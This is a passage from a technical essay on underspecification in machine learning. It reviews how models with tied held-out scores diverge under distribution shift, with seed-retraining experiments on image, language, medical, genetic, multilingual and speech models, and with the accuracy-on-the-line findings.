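In a structural conflict, a model can get the best held-out score only by relying on a cue that fails in deployment. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show, so the ink carries extra information and a model that ignores it would score worse. But the model is meant to help doctors before they have judged the spots, when there is no ink. Wedding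 photographs would present the same conflict if they often showed the dress but not the ceremony. A developer can choose a better member of F* without lowering the held-out score, but in a structural conflict, improving the model's behaviour in deployment means accepting a lower score.

Missing data is harder to separate from underspecification because it often causes the models to tie on the test. The wedding detectors tie only because no training photograph shows a ceremony without a white dress. Some of them still work in the new country. But if the training data contain no information about what a local ceremony looks like, perhaps none of the models will recognise one, and choosing among them can't help.

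A few local examples may not be enough to distinguish these models in practice. Suppose that 2% of the training and test photographs come from the new country. Among models with w1 + w2 = 1, the held-out squared error becomes 0.02 × 2w2², which is zero when the model ignores the dress. A model that weights both cues equally has an error of 0.5 in the new country, but its held-out error is only 0.01, which a developer might treat as equivalent to zero.

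A share of 2% is realistic. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) found in *No Classification without Representation* that, among images whose country they could identify in ImageNet, the large photograph collection behind many image classifiers, 2.1% came from India and 1% from China, compared with around 45% from the United States. They asked people in Hyderabad for pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities, and a classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these as chain mail. Doshi (2018), in *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition*, shows that a classifier trained on another collection, Open Images, similarly failed to apply wedding labels to ceremonies from different parts of the world.

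When Shankar and colleagues mapped which parts of the bridegroom pictures mattered most to the classifier, the maps highlighted the face in every case they examined, so these classifiers may not have learned to look at clothes. Neither study retrained a classifier to see whether an equally accurate copy would have recognised the weddings, so the results don't show whether the failures came from underspecification or missing data.

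Concept shift differs from all of these because the right answer changes. If people in the new country count an engagement party as part of the wedding, a model that perfectly matches the first country's labels has the wrong target. One member of F* might agree with the new labels more than another, but only by luck, and the developer would need local labels to know which one does.

### Incomplete prompts

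Language model researchers also call a prompt "underspecified" when it leaves out something the user wants. This problem arises with a single trained model, whereas D'Amour and colleagues study the many possible models that one pipeline can produce. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. It found that models can often guess the requirements a prompt omits, but not consistently, and that this behaviour is more likely to get worse when the developer updates the model. Adding every requirement to the prompt reduced performance because the models could not reliably follow long lists of instructions.

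A model can misread an incomplete prompt the same way each time, so its answers may not reveal that anything is missing. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this with three coding models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models repeatedly returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's hidden tests required the largest whole number. Such consistent misreadings affected 32% of tasks in LiveCodeBench, one of the three coding benchmarks they used. On another, MBPP, the rate rose from about 10% to over 50% when the researchers made the task descriptions vaguer.

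After training, a model's behaviour depends on more than the user's prompt. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes two hypothetical medical services built on identical weights. One passes on the model's first answer about a drug interaction, and the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines before answering. Because the services behave differently with the same model, picking the right member of F* would not be enough to determine how either treats its patients.

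### Predictive multiplicity and Rashomon sets

Statisticians knew long before deep learning that different models can have nearly the same test error. In 2001 Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose test error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. F* is usually smaller than a Rashomon set because it leaves out models that the pipeline would never return.

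Models with similar test scores can make different predictions even on data like the data they were trained on. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls this predictive multiplicity and measures it by discrepancy and ambiguity. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the chosen model with a single competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. On a dataset about whether American defendants reoffend, a model 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about more than 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

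Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, separate the two ideas by where the disagreement occurs. Predictive multiplicity concerns conflicts on data like the training data, and underspecification concerns behaviour on shifted data. A formula from Marx and colleagues shows why this matters:

- discrepancy ≤ 2 × error of the best model + tolerance

If the best model is wrong on 5% of cases, an equally accurate competitor can disagree with it on at most 10%. If the best model is never wrong, any equally accurate model must agree with it on every case. The formula does not limit disagreement under shift. All the wedding detectors agree on every training photograph, so they have no predictive multiplicity, but in the new country some are perfect and others do no better than a coin toss.

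Disagreement between models on familiar data can still be a useful warning. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such disagreement disproportionately affects people from minority groups. If mail filters with the same test score disagree most about the few London messages from Polish colleagues, the company has a reason to measure accuracy on those messages separately before it expands to Warsaw.

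### Spread between retrained models

D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification by training several copies of a model with different random seeds. They check that the copies score nearly the same on the held-out test, then give them a stress test, an evaluation designed to probe one behaviour that the held-out test does not check. If the copies' scores diverge on the stress test, the training pipeline did not determine that behaviour. A structural conflict, or data too incomplete for any copy to learn the right cue, would instead make all the copies worse by a similar amount.

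The average drop and the spread between copies are separate clues. If the copies drop by 20 points on average, with individual drops ranging from 10 to 30, choosing a better copy recovers some of the loss, but another cause probably accounts for the rest.

Small stress tests can create a false spread in scores between copies. Suppose two copies are equally accurate overall, but exactly one of them is right on 10% of photographs. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.1/100), or about 3.2 percentage points, on a test of 100 photographs, and about 0.3 points on a test of 10,000.

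Agreement between copies also doesn't prove that a pipeline is fully specified. If the wedding detector's starting weights are always close to zero, every copy ends near w1 = w2 = 0.5 and has a squared error of about 0.5 in the new country. The results barely vary across seeds, even though another model with the same held-out score would be perfect there. This would look like a structural conflict to a developer.

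Teney and colleagues found that training from different starting weights does not always produce significantly different models. They therefore trained copies of a model with a penalty that pushes them to respond to different features of the input. In a task that involved answering questions about pictures, this produced three models that gave the same answers on most training and validation data but relied on different parts of the image.

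Varying more than the random seed may reveal more differences between models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends varying both the training sample and the model's settings. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) reports a supporting result from code generation, although it used ambiguous prompts rather than retrained models. Two programs from the same language model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, and two programs from different models did so on 57%.

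### From tied scores to hidden failures

The argument that a strong score can hide a failure has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The pipeline can return many models with practically the same held-out score.
2. Some of these models fail on Q and others do not.
3. The held-out score does not reveal which kind the developer has.
4. Nothing else in the pipeline reliably favours the models that work on Q.
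5. So a model with a strong score may fail on Q without the developer knowing.

Exact ties between models are rare, because two cues seldom coincide in every photograph and a large enough sample from P would eventually separate the models that use them. But the argument from premise 1 needs only practical ties, which seem common. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification had a more than 5% probability of falsely claiming that one model beat another. That estimate did not count differences between random seeds, which make small gaps in score even harder to trust. Greater accuracy has not solved the problem either. D'Amour points out that the gains came from searching ever larger families of models, which offer more ways to do well on the same test.

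Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the examples above cannot establish it for real systems. Training does not draw models from F* at random and may consistently produce similar ones. Models with better test scores also often do better on shifted data. The best evidence for the premise comes from retraining experiments, in which D'Amour and colleagues found substantial variation between seeds in every field they examined.

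Premise 3 is too strong when the test set includes relevant cases, as the London test did with its messages from Polish colleagues. Teney and colleagues conclude that when the data contain no such cases, we can't use performance on familiar data to identify the best model for shifted data without further assumptions.

Developers may reply to premise 4 that they do much more than maximise a score. They add varied data, choose model types that have worked before and run stress tests. Each of these steps can remove bad models from F*, so the premise fails for any behaviour that the developer has tested well. The premise is most plausible for behaviours that nobody on the team thought of, and a team in one country can easily overlook what matters in another.

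A large set of tied models can be an advantage. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that such a set probably contains simple models that people can inspect. On tabular data, a small decision tree often matches a far more complex model. Someone who could read the wedding detector's weights would see that it relied on the dress. If they also knew that brides elsewhere wear red, they would recognize the problem and could switch to another tied model without losing held-out accuracy.

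A benchmark score guarantees performance only on P. The most direct objection to the conclusion is therefore that a buyer who expects a London score to hold in Warsaw has misread it, and the model has no hidden defect. But *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) defines underspecification as the gap between the requirements people have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. A company that sells a wedding detector in India surely has Indian weddings in mind. If it never tests for that requirement, the score can be accurate on P and the model can still fail the company's customers.

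## Experiments that train the same model many times

To find out whether underspecification affects working systems, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with trivial changes, usually a new random seed. They gave copies with nearly equal held-out scores three types of stress test:

- A stratified test splits the ordinary test set into groups and scores each one separately. For the mail filter, this could mean reporting accuracy on the messages from Polish colleagues.
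- A shifted test uses examples from a different distribution, such as mail from the Warsaw office or London mail with added spelling errors.
- A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. Replacing "London" with "Warsaw" in a polite message shouldn't make the filter call it rude.

Copies can differ on a stress test for uninteresting reasons, so the researchers made three checks. First, they compared the spread in stress-test scores with the spread in held-out scores, or with the differences between other types of model. Second, they used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether held-out scores predicted stress-test scores, because if they did, the copies were not really equivalent on the held-out test. This correlation is 1 when two tests put the copies in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Third, they looked for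 signs that the copies differed systematically, and not just through chance errors on different examples.

Experiments that change little besides the random seed probably understate the problem. D'Amour and colleagues expect that also varying settings such as the learning rate would reveal a much larger F*.

### Fifty copies of an image classifier

The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier already trained on another huge image collection, 30 times on ImageNet, varying the random seed and how they set the new starting weights.

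They used two shifted tests. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet test images with artificial damage, such as pixelation. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy across the copies, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
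| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If scores on pixelated images roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation of 2.4 points puts the best and worst of 50 copies about 11 points apart. The same estimate for ordinary images is about half a point. Scores on ordinary images were also little help in choosing a copy, because their correlations with the ImageNet-C scores were too weak to distinguish from zero.

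BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but accuracy still varied among its copies, and on images with altered contrast it varied more than among the ResNet-50 copies. Larger models and more training data therefore did not remove the underspecification.

However, all the copies shared most of the loss in accuracy. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points on average, and choosing the best of 50 copies would recover only about five of them. The main cause must therefore be something other than differences between copies, perhaps a lack of pixelated training images. On ObjectNet, the test most like photographs from unfamiliar homes, the choice of copy made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

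Retraining changed which images the model got wrong. Two separately trained copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images in the same categories. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%. A developer who retrains the model may see the same overall accuracy while individual users see different mistakes.

Averaging the predictions of many copies, as deep ensembles do, improved accuracy on ordinary images. But on pixelated images, even the average of all 50 ResNet-50 copies did no better than the best single copy.

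### Shortcuts in 100 language models

BERT is a language model that developers commonly fine-tuned for specific tasks. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained its large version five times with different seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned each of those models 20 times, which gave 100 models.

One task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the held-out test. In the training data, when the second sentence follows from the first, the two tend to share many words, so a model can do well partly by looking for overlap. A stress test called HANS contains pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" has the same words as "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not follow from it.

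The models' scores varied far more on HANS than on held-out data, and the held-out scores barely predicted the HANS scores (a rank correlation of 0.07). The same was true of most other stress tests, including one that added empty phrases such as "and true is true". Held-out scores were somewhat better at predicting performance on text with spelling errors, with correlations of about 0.4. Doing well on one stress test usually didn't predict doing well on another, so a developer who has tested for word overlap still has to test for whatever else matters in the new setting.

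To measure gender stereotypes, the researchers asked 100 models fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are to compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". They repeated this for many occupations and correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, although all 100 were about equally good at the ordinary similarity task.

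Another task was to identify whom a pronoun refers to. The correlation with American employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. Earlier research had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, across entirely different types of model. Copies from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so some of the difference was present before fine-tuning.

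Accuracy was only weakly related to stereotyping in both tasks. A developer could therefore choose a model that relies less on gender without losing held-out accuracy, which would not be possible if there were a structural conflict between the two goals. But every model showed some stereotyping, so choosing a different seed would reduce the problem without removing it.

Training a model repeatedly on the same data can produce one stereotype every time while another varies between runs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 20 copies of word2vec, an older system that represents words as lists of numbers. All 20 had strong gender associations, but several racial associations were statistically significant in only some copies.

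### Cameras, skin types and hospital routines

The medical experiments are closer to moving a model between places, because clinics differ in their equipment, patients and routines. In one, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from the United States and India. They then tested the copies on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

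The copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera's test set was smaller (287 images, compared with 3,712), but the difference in spread remained significant after allowing for this (p = 0.007). On the familiar cameras, two copies' predicted risks matched the real rate of disease about equally well, but on the new camera one copy's matched much better than the other's. A clinic with that camera could therefore get misleading risk estimates, depending on which copy it used.

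The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions and scored them separately by skin type, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from light to dark. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than it did overall. To see whether small groups explained this, they shuffled the skin-type labels many times and recalculated the spread:

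| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the result for skin type IV looked systematic. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time by chance alone. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the evidence is too weak to show that the seed affects how well the model works for people with different skin types.

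Another model predicts acute kidney injury from the records of American hospital patients. These records reflect both the patient's condition and the hospital's practices. For example, staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning, so a test at another hour can be a sign that a doctor is worried. A model that relies on the timing of tests may fail in a hospital with a different schedule.

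The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. For records from midnight to 6 a.m., the gap between the best and worst versions grew from 1.2 to 2.0 points on the study's accuracy scale.

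The effect on individual patients was larger. The researchers moved early-morning records to the evening and compared two versions of the model that differed only in their seed. One version withdrew 1,700 warnings and the other 1,663, but only 646 of these warnings were the same.

In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day performed as well as the others on the ordinary test. Removing this cue was not a complete solution, though, because the time could still be inferred from the model's other inputs with 85% accuracy.

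### A genetic risk score in another population

The experiment closest to a change of population used genetic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many variants. The scores predicted the fluid pressure inside the eye, which affects the risk of glaucoma. The data came from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

D'Amour and colleagues found 4,054 genetic variants associated with eye pressure and sorted them into 129 clusters of largely interchangeable variants. They made 1,000 sets by taking one variant from each cluster. They used the standard method for choosing the best representatives for one set and picked variants at random for the other 999.

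For each set, they fitted a model to 82,309 British participants, using the 129 variants along with age, sex and body mass index. They then tested all 1,000 models on 9,662 other British participants and on 14,898 participants they classed as "non-British". They assigned this label by measuring how far each person's DNA lay from that of a typical participant who identified as British.

The standard set did slightly better than the others on the British test but had no advantage among non-British participants, for whom the models' performance varied far more. Most models still did better than one that used only age, sex and body mass index, but by a smaller and less predictable margin.

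The rank correlation between British and non-British performance was only 0.135, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.20. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the model with the best British score would typically come about a third of the way down the non-British ranking. Some of this weakness is expected, because the British scores were so close that their order was partly chance. The British test therefore cannot separate nearly equal models, but a clearly better British score might still be informative.

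Adding participants from other populations could help separate the variants that affect eye pressure from those that only occur alongside them. At the time, more than three quarters of the people in widely used genetic studies had European ancestry, although this group makes up less than a quarter of the world's population.

The experiment groups people by ancestry, which is not the same as culture. A woman who grew up in Leeds with Ghanaian parents may be culturally British but fall into the non-British group. The experiment also doesn't test norms or disputed labels, because an instrument measures eye pressure and no one has to judge it. It applies to culture by analogy, since two cues that always occur together in one population, like the ceremony and the white dress in the wedding photographs, may occur separately in another.

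### How much of the spread is noise?

Jordan (2023) argued in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that noise from finite test sets explains most of the variation between training runs on familiar data.

Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs. The highest- and lowest-scoring copies differed by 1.4 points on the test set. But when Jordan split the test images into halves, the top quarter of copies on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so their random seeds had not produced better models.

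The variation between copies has a genuine part, which would remain on an infinitely large test, and a part that comes from the particular test images:

- (observed standard deviation)² ≈ (genuine standard deviation)² + (noise)²
- noise² = average of e(1 − e) over the test images / number of test images

Here e is the share of copies that get a given image wrong. An image adds the most noise when half of the copies get it wrong, and none when all of them get it right. For CIFAR-10, the noise was 0.145 points and the observed standard deviation was 0.149, which leaves a genuine standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

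This supports the first step of D'Amour and colleagues' method, since it suggests that copies with nearly equal held-out scores do perform equally well on P. But it also means that a spread in stress-test scores needs checking before anyone attributes it to the models.

Jordan also found that copies of a model differed more under shift. The genuine standard deviation in accuracy between 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, was 0.03 points on ImageNet and 0.07 on a newer test set designed to match it. It rose to 0.18 points on ObjectNet and 0.26 on a set of sketches. Jordan did not know why shift has this effect. The differences are still small. Among 50 copies, one would expect about one pair to differ by more than a point on the sketches.

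The same reasoning can be applied to the earlier experiments:

- **Pixelated images:** this result survives easily. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy of 19.7%, noise can account for a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, and the observed figure was 2.4.
- **ObjectNet:** the spread is genuine, as both Jordan's estimate and a separate test by D'Amour and colleagues indicate, but it has little effect on overall accuracy.
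- **BERT:** most of the results probably survive. Copies from the same pretraining run had similar stress-test scores, which independent chance errors would not produce.
- **Genetic risk score:** a small test cannot explain the wider spread among non-British participants, because there were more of them than British ones.
- **Retinal and skin models:** the retinal result allows for the small test set but rests on ten copies. The skin result remains uncertain.

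Jordan also found that training can be unstable without any distribution shift. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the genuine standard deviation on familiar data was 2.08 points for the large version and 0.21 for the smaller one. Differences between copies on a stress test are therefore evidence of underspecification only if the copies score about the same on the held-out test, as the BERT models did in the inference task.

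Fixing the seed would leave a model's behaviour just as arbitrary. Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else. After long training, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with different seeds.

### Copies that agree in English

Several studies have applied the retraining method across languages. In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a model pretrained on text in many languages, to sort news documents by topic. They used only English examples and repeated the training ten times. The copies scored 96.8% to 97.7% in English, but 63.4% to 78.4% in French and 60.6% to 67.7% in Japanese.

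The 15-point range in French is far too large to be noise. With 4,000 test documents, the scores of ten equally good copies would typically differ by about two points at most. The result is less clear for the study's other task, natural language inference, where the range in each of 14 other languages was between 1.6 and 4.3 points. The smallest of these ranges could be noise.

Unlike the other task's texts, the inference questions were professional translations of the English ones. Keung and colleagues think this is why English accuracy was a better guide to accuracy in other languages on that task. If so, a translated test may understate how much copies of the model would differ on text that people wrote in their own language.

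Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*, tested whether underspecification causes this spread. From the same starting weights, they trained one model on English examples alone and another on English plus a second language. They then blended the two sets of weights:

- blended weights = α × (weights of the bilingual model) + (1 − α) × (weights of the English-only model)

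As α rose from 0 to 1, performance in English stayed about the same, while performance in the second language improved steadily. The pattern held across four tasks and eight target languages, and also when Arabic replaced English as the source language.

A model can therefore do well in the second language without doing worse in English, so there is no structural conflict. But training on English examples alone doesn't favor such a model over others that do equally well in English. This is a problem of both underspecification and missing data, since examples in the second language would favor the models that do well in both. Wu and colleagues suggest that even a few such examples can help.

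The same problem can appear across accents and ethnic groups within one language. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model to 460 hours of English audiobooks six times, each with a different random seed. The six copies' error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by 8.57 points, and the copy with the best audiobook score did worst there.

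The seed also affected how much the model's error rate differed between groups. On a dataset labelled by ethnicity, the error rate for Black speakers, the group with the highest rate, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual 95% interval for a single copy was only 1.76 points wide, so a report on one copy would have understated the uncertainty.

Ginjala and colleagues compared the effects of the seed and audio compression, a design choice that determines how much detail the language model receives. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, while compression accounted for 8.3%. For gaps by age and gender, compression mattered much more than the seed.

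Enlarging a test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the interval for a single copy's score nine times narrower but left the spread between seeds almost unchanged. If that spread had come mainly from the noise of a small test set, it should have shrunk too.

More training data helped when the data were also more varied. With 960 hours that included more difficult recordings, the seed had a larger effect than compression on only 6 of 30 fairness measures, down from 23. Increasing the clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours had widened the spread between seeds. This fits the idea that new data reduce underspecification only if they distinguish between the tied models, but the study was too small to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

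### Large language models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that because retraining a large language model is expensive, researchers rarely compare results across several seeds, even when they repeat only the fine-tuning.

One recent exception is *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, in which Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to write out its reasoning in Greek, a language with relatively little training data. They trained it three times, changing only the random seed, and tested it on 1,000 Greek questions about mathematics, common sense and logic.

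| Run | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 3 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method that the researchers had measured. This comparison invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. For example, a training set they had built from the examples with the best-structured reasoning did no better than a random selection of the same size.

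The second run's overall score, an average of the three subjects, was lower almost entirely because of the drop in logic. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that such swings can come from a change in the model's default answer. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model identified as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model now tended to answer "unknown".

Some behaviours hardly varied between runs. In all three, the typical reasoning was entirely in Greek, and its median length was between 132 and 152 words. The language result is weaker evidence of consistency, because a measure at its maximum has little room to vary. Length had no such limit, so it is better evidence that training can determine one behaviour while another still depends on the random seed.

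Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Training choices can still matter. Adding a second phase of training made a difference of 6.9 points that held across 15 separately trained models.

Unlike the copies in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, which tied on a held-out test and then diverged on a stress test, the copies in this study already differed in their main test scores. This is evidence of unstable training, like Jordan's result for the large version of BERT, and does not by itself show underspecification. Someone comparing two Greek models still faces the same practical problem, because a gap of a few points between single runs may reflect only the seed.

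Pretraining can also be unstable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for eight copies of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy varied greatly between copies on many benchmarks, but performance was fairly stable on one test of common sense and in predicting Wikipedia text. Large differences remained when the copies received the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

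Copies of a model can have nearly the same average loss and still differ on particular kinds of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured a standard deviation of only about 0.008 in average loss across training runs of small language models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that copies gave to each possible next word. Copies of larger models grew more alike late in training, but copies of smaller models never fully did. Copies agreed more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and words that carry most of the meaning. The study did not examine cultural terms, but the names of local dishes, ceremonies and customs are often rare in training data, so copies may well differ more on them than an average over all text would suggest.

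## Does a better test score predict better performance elsewhere?

Retraining experiments compare models with nearly equal held-out scores. Developers often choose between models whose scores are much further apart, and then the model with the higher score usually performs better on shifted data too. This pattern is the best evidence against the worry that a strong score hides failures.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test, and on most tests the points fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit.

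| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New test set built by Recht and colleagues | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs in the same ten categories | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | New test set collected in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst-scoring world region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
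| Wildlife cameras (models pretrained on ImageNet) | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras (models trained from scratch) | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data from the same source changed both its test score and its performance elsewhere, but not the linear relationship between them.

The satellite test comes closest to a cultural shift, because it scores each model on the region where that model does worst. But the training images came from all the regions, so the result doesn't show how well a model would perform in a region missing from the training data.

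### Slope, intercept and residual

The lines are straightest when accuracy is converted to a scale that stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. On this scale, called the probit scale, z(50%) = 0, z(84%) = 1 and z(97.7%) = 2, as for standard deviations on a bell curve. Each model then satisfies:

- z(shifted accuracy) = slope × z(held-out accuracy) + intercept + residual

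The slope is the share of an improvement on the held-out test that carries over to the shifted data. The intercept sets the general level. If it is negative, a model that scores 50% on a two-choice held-out test scores below 50% on the shifted one. The residual is how far one model is above or below the line.

R² depends on the residuals and the spread of scores, so it can equal 1 even when the models perform poorly for a population. The table shows three invented populations in which every model lies exactly on the fitted line.

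| Held-out accuracy | Slope 1, intercept 0 | Slope 1, intercept −1 | Slope 0.3, intercept 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 65% |
| 95% | 95% | 74% | 69% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 76% |

The model with the best held-out score is the best choice for all three populations. But to reach 90% accuracy on the population with the low intercept, a model needs a held-out score of 98.9%. On the population with the shallow slope, it needs 99.999%, or about one mistake in 100,000 examples. If Warsaw had that shallow slope, improving the mail filter's London score would be an impractical way to help the Warsaw office.

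Different training data can sometimes move the line that relates the two test scores. When Miller and colleagues applied models trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 categories without further training, the models formed a new line with a smaller gap between the two scores. Fine-tuning such models on CIFAR-10 put them back on the original line. If nearly all models share a drop in accuracy, and more data from the same source can't reduce it, the drop seems more likely to come from missing data than from an unlucky choice among models with equal test scores.

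### Why tied models can still differ

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 whose accuracy on ordinary images had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If accuracy on pixelated images rose one point for every point gained on ordinary images, its standard deviation would also be 0.1 points. It was 2.4 points, so differences in accuracy on ordinary images can explain almost none of the variation on pixelated ones.

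This is compatible with a good line. Suppose that a varied collection of models has a standard deviation of 10 points on the held-out test, that the slope is one in percentage points, and that the residuals have a standard deviation of 2.4 points:

- varied models: R² = 10² / (10² + 2.4²) = 0.95
- tied copies: R² = 0.1² / (0.1² + 2.4²) = 0.002

The residuals are the same size whether the models' held-out scores differ by tens of points or tie. They are small compared with a difference of tens of points, but when the held-out scores tie, they determine which model does better on the shifted test. Under the same assumptions, a model that leads by five points on the held-out test has a 93% chance of also leading on the shifted one, while a model that leads by one point has a 62% chance.

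With the same 10-point spread, a linear fit with an R² of 0.995 implies residuals of only about 0.7 points, so the random seed can't matter much for overall accuracy on a shift like Recht and colleagues' new test set. The seed also mattered little on ObjectNet.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain the line. Each of two categories is a bell-shaped cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction the classifier relies on, so this movement barely affects the classifier. Every classifier then lies near a line with slope α/γ and intercept zero.

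The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. If someone chooses the direction after inspecting them, the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data can disappear. A cultural shift may also not be independent of the classifiers, since a change from white to red wedding dresses alters the cue that some wedding detectors have learned.

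The theory also predicts a weaker link between test scores and performance elsewhere when a shift changes how the inputs vary together. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, but standard random noise alters each pixel independently. Adding such noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

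The most worrying exception is Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of breast-tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their samples differently. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The variation remained after the researchers averaged each type of model's results over ten training runs, so the random seed alone doesn't explain it. Strong data augmentation (training on artificially altered copies of the images) reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

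### When better scores go with worse results

On Camelyon17, a better test score can even predict worse performance elsewhere. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained each network's last layer with ten further seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Among the versions of nearly every network, those with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The pattern was clearer when they also trained versions to rely on different features.

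They then plotted only the versions trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together. The downward slope disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar held-out scores but very different scores on the shifted data. Earlier studies could have missed the reversal for the same reason.

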